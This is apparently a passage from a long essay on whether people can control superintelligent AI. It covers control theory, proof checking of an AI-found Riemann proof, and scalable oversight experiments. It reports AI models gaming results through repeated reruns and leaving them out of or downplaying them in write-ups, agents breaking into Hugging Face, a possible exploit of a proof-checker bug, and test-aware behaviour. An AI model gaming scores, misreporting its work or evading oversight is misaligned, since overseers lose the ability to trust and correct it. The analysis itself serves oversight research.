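The mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth both argued in blog posts that the theorem does not establish what its title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree with them in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

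One reason is the word "every", since a regulator can be perfect without being a model. If the house had a gas heater and an electric one that worked equally well, a thermostat could pick one at random on cold days and still keep the room at exactly 20 °C. Its response would not be a function of the weather, so it would not be a model. Conant and Ashby admit this, but call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

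The word "model" causes more trouble. It usually means something that represents the parts of a system and how they interact, and that can be used to work out what the system will do. A list of three responses does not do that. The last column of the table shows how weak the definition is. A thermostat stuck on "full" keeps the room at an unbearable 35 °C in all weathers, so its entropy is 0 and it counts as optimal. Its response is the same whatever the weather, but a constant response is still a function of the weather, so it also counts as a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby mention another definition of success, which requires the outcome to be in a set of good ones, but their proof does not use it.

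Wentworth also points out that the proof assumes that the regulator observes S directly. A thermostat that receives the weather as an input does not need to build a model of the weather to respond to it.

Most real thermostats measure the temperature of the room, not the weather, and turn on the heater when the room gets too cold. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. A cow does better because nerves in its skin detect ice-cold air blowing past, and it generates extra heat before its blood has cooled.

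A controller that responds only to errors leaves some error. A thermostat, for example, lets a room cool by a degree before it turns on the heater, which hardly anyone minds. So people can control some things without knowing what disturbs them, if they can tolerate the first mistake. MIRI claims that developers must control a superintelligence on the first critical try, which amounts to saying that they can't tolerate a first mistake.

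### Better theorems with narrower conclusions

The internal model principle, a related result from control engineering, has a sounder proof. Wonham (2018) says informally, in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

Suppose a car's cruise control adds 10 units of thrust for every km/h the car is below its target speed, and a hill requires 20 extra units. The car will settle 2 km/h below its target, because without an error there would be no extra thrust. A more sensitive control would shrink the error but not remove it. Engineers remove it with an integrator, which keeps adding thrust while the car is too slow and then holds the thrust steady. An integrator can hold a constant value with no further input, which makes it a model of a hill with a constant slope.

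This model represents only the feature that matters in the source of the disturbance, and nothing about how the engine works. Similarly, a river pilot needs a model of the river much more than a model of the boiler. Wonham quotes Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to learn the shape of the river so well that he could steer by the shape in his head.

The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. A driver who doesn't mind going 2 km/h too slowly can do without the integrator. Ruffini (2025) adds in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that the classical proof covers linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and that there is generally no equally strong version for other systems. The classical proof therefore doesn't cover human societies or AI agents, which are not linear.

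In Wentworth's repair of the original theorem, the regulator receives some information, keeps only a summary, and later learns which task it must do using that summary. Suppose a caretaker reads a weather forecast, writes a note and throws the forecast away. If the only possible task is deciding whether to heat the house, the note need only record that the day will be cold. If the caretaker may also have to water the garden or secure the shutters, the note must cover rain and wind as well. Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest note that allows the best decision on all of them contains exactly the probabilities that the forecast supports. "Varied enough" means that any difference in those probabilities would change the best decision on at least one task. Such a note can fairly be called a model, but the caretaker needs it only because the tasks are so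 varied.

Virgo and colleagues take the opposite approach and prove a result that holds for every good regulator. They start from a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some of these joint states form a group that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the group. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new information, much as a reasonable person's would, although the agent may forget some of what it has learned.

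Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer always attributes the same belief to it, that the door is somewhere it should be. They contrast it with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with the evidence. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model. They also stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, because another observer could interpret the same system differently.

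Ruffini's own theorem lies between these results. He counts a regulator as good if the record of outcomes has a shorter complete description with the regulator than without it. The larger the saving, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. If the saving is 20 bits, the probability that they share 10 bits or fewer is at most an unknown constant times about one in a thousand. But a regulator can share information with the world without containing a working copy of it. The probabilities also come from a rule that favours short programs, whereas engineers choose their designs deliberately. They often build simple devices, such as safety switches, that hold one quantity steady while carrying almost no information about the world.

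The versions of the claim that require a controller to have a substantial model apply only under demanding conditions, such as perfect regulation or a wide range of tasks. The version that covers every good regulator defines "model" so loosely that a doorstop would have one. No version shows that a controller must understand the internal mechanism of what it controls.

### The law of requisite variety

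Ashby had published a simpler limit on control, the law of requisite variety, in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The law concerns how many different responses a controller has, regardless of what the controller understands.

Suppose a current pushes a boat off course by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, all equally likely. That makes 16 possible disturbances, or 4 bits. The helmsman can see the error but has only four possible corrections (2 bits) of 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. The helmsman can reduce the error to one of four values (2 bits), 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, by always choosing the largest correction that does not overshoot.

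No other set of four corrections could leave fewer. After any given correction, the 16 pushes lead to 16 different headings. Each correction can therefore produce a particular heading from only one push, and four corrections can produce it from at most four. Sixteen pushes must then lead to at least 16/4 = 4 headings. Measured in bits:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

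Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". With eight corrections, for example, the helmsman could not reduce the number of possible headings below two, and would need 16 to always hold the same one.

The law sets a minimum on how many different outcomes remain, but it doesn't limit how bad they are. The helmsman is never more than 3 degrees off course, which may be good enough. The law also assumes that if the controller responds in the same way to different disturbances, their effects will differ. A tortoise's shell breaks this assumption, because many kinds of bites and blows have much the same negligible effect on it. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to watch the opponent closely and parry each attack. If something like a shell merged the helmsman's disturbances into groups of four with the same effect, it would remove another 2 bits of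 variety, and the law would allow the helmsman to hold a single heading with only four corrections.

People often quote the law without this qualification, as a rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* notes that this version "does not hold in general". A bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

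Ashby presents his law as a fact about how symbols can be arranged in a table, so no new machine could refute it. But the law's assumption doesn't hold if a machine blocks disturbances the way a shell does.

### Applying both results to people and AI

The law of requisite variety seems to make controlling a superintelligence hopeless. Suppose an AI system might propose any of a million equally likely plans, and its overseer can only approve or reject each one. The plans have about 20 bits of variety and the overseer's decision has 1, so apparently half a million outcomes must remain possible.

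But this calculation assumes that rejecting different plans leads to different outcomes. If the veto works, nothing happens whichever plan is rejected, so the overseer can block a million plans as easily as two. An overseer who wants to benefit from the AI's good plans has the harder job of telling them apart from the bad ones. By another form of Ashby's law, a regulator cannot remove more variety than the information it can pass on. A person who has time to read 50 plans a day cannot give 10,000 plans a day the individual responses they need.

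Chin and colleagues add a distinction between the variety a system has and the variety it will use. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that doesn't help if its settings never let it run at full power. Similarly, OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents' run in June 2026 but let it continue, so the problem was not a lack of available responses.

Chin and colleagues also accept the good regulator theorem as stated, and conclude that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it is trying to influence. The proof doesn't support such a general requirement. A controller that holds an outcome steady without waiting for errors does have to know what affects that outcome, but this may be far simpler than the system's internals. For example, a company can keep an AI purchasing agent from spending more than $1,000 a month by giving it a payment card with that limit,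 provided the card is the agent's only way to spend money. The bank has to track the balance, but it doesn't need to know why the agent buys what it does or how its network works.

The job becomes much harder if the company wants the agent to protect the company's reputation, because almost anything the agent writes could affect it, and the damage might appear only months later. Wentworth's theorem explains the difference by showing that the model a controller needs grows with the range of decisions that may depend on it. People who want to cap one quantity therefore need a much smaller model than people who want to steer a superintelligence wisely on any question that comes up. The theorem also suggests that an AI system able to do well at a very wide range of tasks will itself need a detailed model of the world, including the people who oversee it.

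### A system that takes its controller into account

Conant and Ashby assume that the system's events occur with fixed frequencies, or with frequencies that change slowly enough for the regulator to keep up. This suits a thermostat, because the weather does not respond to it. In Ashby's game, the disturbance moves first, the regulator sees the move, and the table of outcomes is fixed. A capable AI system with goals its controllers did not share could break all of these assumptions. It could adapt its actions to their responses, act where they are not looking, and find options that were never in their table.

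The purchasing agent, for example, could persuade an employee to buy something for it, or it could open its own account. The bank's model of the balance would still be accurate, but it would no longer cover everything that affects the company's spending. OpenAI's agents likewise found ways onto the internet that its staff had not foreseen.

The best reply to the reassuring examples of thermostats and payment cards is that a controller facing a strategic opponent has to know what the opponent might try, and an opponent that outperforms the controller will think of more options. This restores part of the argument from understanding. But it doesn't show that control is impossible, because people still choose what a system is connected to before they run it. An agent with no access to money, networks or persuadable people has few ways to spend anything, though it would also be much less useful.

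People can also act at random to limit what an opponent gains from predicting them. Suppose a guard has time to check one of four doors each night. If the guard follows a fixed rota, an intruder who knows it will never be caught. If the guard picks a door at random, even a clever intruder runs a one-in-four risk each night, and the guard doesn't need to know anything about intruders. Conant and Ashby's proof treats randomness as unnecessary complexity, which is correct for disturbances like weather that can't anticipate a rule, but not for an opponent who can. Random checks still miss the intruder three nights out of four on average, so they work only if people can tolerate several failures before catching the intruder.

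### Control without knowledge of the mechanism

People rely on many things without knowing how they work. Doctors use electrocardiogram machines this way, and patients with a new pacemaker often check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop as they learn to trust it. Shen (2022) uses such cases in *Trust in AI* to argue that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system.

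Shen defines trust by a contract that specifies what the system must do and on what kind of data. Evaluating trust means estimating, from the system's behaviour, how likely it is to fulfil the contract. Someone who can run the system on any task and any data can do this without looking inside it, so evaluating trust does not require interpretability.

The argument that having a model is not sufficient for control relies on the limits of inspection. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they have to test a long one. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Similarly, regulators require trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing.

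Shen's title also calls the ability to run a system at will both necessary and sufficient for trust, but the text allows that inspection alone may be enough when the system and the contract are both simple. The claim of sufficiency holds in principle if people can test the system on the cases that matter, but they may not have those cases. Early medical models, for example, did well on one hospital's data and then worse than hoped at another.

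Shen also treats AI as a deterministic tool without agency, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. This is a reasonable description of a program that reads X-rays, but determinism offers little protection against a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a system can be deterministic, because a test and a real situation are different inputs. A tester who could reproduce the real situation exactly would see the bad behaviour, but for an agent at work in the world, that would mean reproducing everything it has read and done so far.

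Shen accepts that in such cases interpretability can reveal a failure before anyone has thought to test for it. One analysis, for example, found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by detecting spoons. Interpretability also helps when people cannot fully specify the contract, as is usual for a system meant to do things they have not thought of. Its drawback is that people then have to decide whether to trust the explanation.

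Medicine is the strongest everyday example of controlling something without knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still disagree about its mechanism. The effective dose is close to a harmful one, so doctors measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. They need to know how the dose affects the blood level and how the blood level affects the patient, and trials can establish both. But trials can miss a harm that nobody looks for. Doctors prescribed thalidomide as a safe sedative in the late 1950s, before they discovered that it caused severe birth defects. A superintelligence would have far more effects to look for and, unlike a drug, could recognise a trial and behave better until it ended.

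People who hire experts face a problem closer to that of controlling a superintelligence, because an expert can recognise a test. Shen notes that people bet on strong chess players because of their past results, without following their reasoning. A record is good evidence when the player has no reason to lose on purpose, but much weaker evidence about someone who gains by behaving well until the stakes are high. Bernard Madoff's clients received statements showing steady gains for many years before the fraud collapsed in 2008. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst with no access to the firm's books, had been warning regulators since 2000 that Madoff's stated strategy could not produce such returns. He could see this because he understood investment about as well as anyone inside the firm. Clients of human experts can usually find another equally capable expert, but people dealing with a superintelligence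 would have to rely on another AI system and decide whether to trust it too.

Chip design depends less on anyone's honesty. Software places the components of a modern processor, which may number in the billions, and no engineer could explain every position. Other programs then check that the wires connect the right parts, that signals arrive on time and that a factory can make the chip. These checks work equally well whatever the designer's motives or intelligence, but they cover only the properties that somebody has specified. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws that lets an attacker work out secret data from how long a processor takes over certain operations. The affected processors had passed their makers' tests, which checked that the answers were right but not whether the timing revealed secrets. That leak was accidental, but a designer more capable than the people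 who write the checks could deliberately add one that the checks would miss.

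## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checking without understanding

Mathematics allows stricter checks than chip design does, because a program can test every step of an argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge published no ordinary paper in English, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's library of definitions and proved theorems) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

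Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains it in terms of prime numbers. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of all the others. One would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the difference between the expected and true counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which is 1,000 for a million.

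Alpöge guided the work, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 17 months, so the Lean community accepted the proof long before anyone could have read it.

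### How a program checks a proof

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

A formal proof extends this to whole arguments. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a rule that a program can apply mechanically. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). The program confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) and that any whole number multiplied by 2 is even, regardless of how anyone thought of m + n.

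Most of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part. It passes the finished steps to a small program called the kernel, which accepts them only if each one follows logically. The kernel avoids the problem that makes a perfect harm-checker impossible, because it only has to check whether the given steps prove a statement, not determine whether the statement is true.

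A person who wants to rely on a theorem can therefore skip the proof, but still has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four:

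1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? It comes from Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid, with no help from a bug in the kernel? Several separately written checkers accepted it.

The statement takes up one line. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is needed because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no value at 1. Nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Claude's proof, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it more than a year earlier.

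Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the possibility that an author assumed the hypothesis as an extra axiom. One of the checkers Sutherland ran checked about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but they published everything needed to repeat the checks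 without it.

### Fooling the checker

A proof checker can also become a target. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel had failed to inspect one part of the proof, and an unrelated bug in an older version of nanoda, the main outside checker, let the same part through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

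In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of outside checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Several checkers are therefore better than one, but the Collatz case shows that two can fail together.

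A better remedy is a checker that comes with its own proof. In October, De Moura (2026) announced one called con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent and the computer runs the program correctly. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner.

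Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Relying on con-leche alone would be worrying, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which are both older, also accepted the proof. If the proof is invalid, all of these programs are wrong about it. Aaronson thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, but saw no sign that one had. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an AI agent try to do so unless somebody asked it to.

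Unlike most proxies, a proof checker is something people can in principle repair completely. Once it accepts only valid steps, a more powerful search will not find a loophole.

### What understanding still adds

Mathematicians could check Claude's proof, but they had none of the other three abilities that people call understanding. They could not have predicted its route, they cannot yet explain why it works, and nobody traced how Claude's network produced it. Checking it is still enough for them to use the Riemann hypothesis in other proofs. The case refutes the broad claim that people cannot rely on what they cannot follow, and it does so with a proof from a system that has surpassed them.

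Proofs written for human readers can be unreliable too. On the day of Alpöge's release, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Mowshowitz writes that Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready, and that readers using AI reported problems within hours. In October OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since turned out to contain a sign error.

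Understanding still matters for other reasons, as a second AI proof from that month shows. On November 6, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had settled a central question about quantum computers. For yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers can be only polynomially faster than ordinary ones. If a quantum computer has to look at the data 100 times, an ordinary one might have to look some fixed power of 100 times, but not 2^100 times.

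The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture also has a Lean certificate, but human experts have understood it too, and four computer scientists have written an exposition. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives both the certificate and the experts' understanding as reasons to believe the proof, though he had not yet understood it himself. The experts probably added little to the certainty that the theorem is true, but they added ideas that other people can learn and use on other problems.

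People also need to understand what a theorem means, because a proof checker cannot catch a mistaken interpretation. One professor told 137,000 followers that the result had ended "the dream of quantum supremacy", when it rules out only one kind of speed-up, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist.

People have barely begun to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein wrote a guide to it with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long and still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Aaronson expects that understanding the proof will take years, and people may need AI to do it. OpenAI's system proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read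 without AI help.

### When the formal statement is not what people meant

Errors in a formal statement are harder to catch than errors in a proof, because the kernel cannot check the statement against what the author meant. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean and forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement.

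A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to state that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but gets one symbol wrong:

intended: ∀ n, ∃ p, p > n **∧** (p and p + 2 are prime)

written: ∀ n, ∃ p, p > n **→** (p and p + 2 are prime)

The intended line means that for every n there is a p that is greater than n, with p and p + 2 both prime. The written line means that for every n there is a p such that *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = n proves the written line, because n is not greater than itself and so the condition never applies. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but we would learn nothing about primes from the theorem.

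So the formal statement is a proxy for what its author meant. If developers let an AI system write its own statements and rewarded it for every accepted proof, they would reward mistakes like this one.

Real formal statements can also cover less than readers might expect. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Buzzard discusses, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did. Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines. Some of them describe the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable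 case because its statement is short, and people had already vetted both the statement and the definitions behind it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that checked code may not match the written proof it accompanies. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. This is a good reason not to trust a written proof just because the accompanying code compiled. But it doesn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right, and Alpöge had released no written proof that the code could fail to match.

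### Work that no program can check

Most of what people want from AI has no formal statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI models could do AI research. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen.

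Neither came close. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training and excluded gains from outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. If luck alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 runs will beat the average by almost 2 points. The models' records show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted its reruns from its own.

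The test had a score, but no program could determine whether that score came from a new idea, so Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves. Bad writing or boasting in a Lean proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but a research report is useful only if readers can trust its account of what happened.

This isn't a controlled comparison. Alpöge guided Claude over a long period, while the models in Epoch's test worked alone, and inventing a training method may be harder for models than proving theorems. But models also fell short in another test. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

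A reliable checker also helps developers train more capable systems. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he includes making better AI. Epoch's result suggests that at least part of AI research is not yet easy to test. If Yudkowsky is right about the rest, checkable work could produce very capable systems that people then use for work they cannot check.

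Checking a result also does not control the system that produced it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he opened it in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on a copy of the Riemann proof that contained no runnable code. A system can cause serious harm even when its answer is correct. In July, OpenAI's agents had the right flags for their test and still broke into Hugging Face.

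### Verified software and guaranteed-safe AI

Proofs can help limit what a system does, provided people can state the limit. Amazon Web Services, for example, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers write a model of the software in Lean, prove that the model is secure, and then test whether the real program gives the same answers as the model.

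Such connections are a common weak point. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified code relied on assumptions about unverified software. A specification can also leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will meet it.

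Formal proofs are becoming much quicker to produce. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Anthropic's agents produced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Con-leche is some evidence that AI can now do similar work on software, and it runs fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

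In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proofs of safety are the only path to controllable general AI. In their plan, powerful AI would find the proofs and a simple program would check them, so nobody would need to understand the AI. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme follows a similar plan, with a verifier that relies on a model of the world.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The safety rule is that the patient's blood sugar must not fall below 4 millimoles per litre, and in the model each unit of insulin lowers it by at most 2. If the level is 10, the verifier will accept a dose of up to 3 units, however the AI chose it. But the model would be wrong if the patient had just exercised and each unit lowered the level by 3. The proof would still be valid for the model, but a 3-unit dose would bring the patient's level down to 1, which could be fatal.

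Andrew Dickson raised this problem in 2024, and Großmann raised it later. For the pump, a reasonable answer is for engineers to measure how patients respond and assume the worst case, a fall of 3 per unit, which limits the dose to 2 units. The dose will sometimes be smaller than ideal, but it will be safe if the measurements cover patients like this one.

That answer works much less well for a superintelligence advising a government, because nobody could measure the worst case. It would be easy to prove that the system obeys some rules, such as a ban on network connections, but that would not show whether its advice is good. To judge the advice, people would need some other way to evaluate answers that no program can check.

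## Weaker judges overseeing stronger AI systems

If a superintelligence gives advice that no program can check, someone less capable will have to judge it. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight, and most give the overseer help from other AI systems.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Suppose two systems disagree about the sum of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add up. Each system has to state a sum for each half of the list. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, where the debate continues. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

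Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater may produce an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater cannot find the flaw in a reasonable time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate to reduce this problem, but their results are theoretical.

Developers could instead train a strong system on a weaker supervisor's labels and hope that it learns the task without copying the supervisor's mistakes, an approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. Developers could also build a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

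### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most of these experiments the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

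The earliest experiments, in 2022, found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with human debaters and a text that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were stronger.

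Much of this benefit may have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge could not see. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the benefit of debate was smaller and less consistent. Those tasks are more relevant to superintelligence, whose main advantage over its judge would be in reasoning about evidence rather than in having access to more of it.

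In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the main early study of weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and measured how much of the performance gap the training closed. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong one would be right 90 per cent of the time after training on correct labels, then a strong model that scores 78 per cent after training on the weak labels has closed three-fifths of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, training usually closed only about a tenth of the gap. The preference result matters more for the argument from proxies, because reward models predict people's preferences.

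A stronger model can outperform the weaker model that trains it because it already knows much of the task and random mistakes are hard to imitate. Systematic mistakes are easier to imitate, and Burns and colleagues warned that future models may be very good at predicting what humans would say, including where humans are wrong.

### Measuring oversight as the gap grows

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system gets stronger. Engels and colleagues set out to measure this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's expected score depends only on D, the number of points by which the opponent is ahead:

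expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Equally rated players each expect to score 50 per cent. A player rated 200 points below their opponent expects to score 24 per cent, one rated 400 points below expects about 9 per cent, and one rated 800 points below expects 1 per cent.

The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They had up to 14 models play against each other in four games, with each model playing both the overseer and the system being overseen. Each model got a separate rating for each role in each game. A 400-point gap in general capability therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 9 per cent chance of successful oversight, because a game may favour one side, and general capability may help one side more than the other.

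They expected the relation between general capability g and a game rating to follow a line with two plateaus:

- **Below g₁**, the model is too weak to play properly, and its rating stays at a minimum.
- **Between g₁ and g₂**, the rating rises by α points for each point of general capability.
- **Above g₂**, the model plays as well as anyone can, and its rating stays at a maximum.

They confirmed this pattern in a simple game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Once a model has found the perfect strategy, more intelligence doesn't help. The upper plateau matters for superintelligence because a cleverer opponent cannot outplay an overseer when both have reached it. A sound proof checker is in much the same position as that overseer.

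The four oversight games were less tidy, and the projections from them assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

| Game | What the overseer judges | Effect of higher general capability | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which of two answers is right, after three rounds of argument | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Which one of six players is secretly working against the rest | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
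| Backdoor Code | Whether a program contains a hidden fault | Both sides improve, the authors of the faults faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | How to stop an AI from escaping in a story told by a narrator model | Overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate means that a much weaker judge gets almost nothing from the debate, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. The rate is far higher than in the other games, but an overseer who acted at random would almost never win those.

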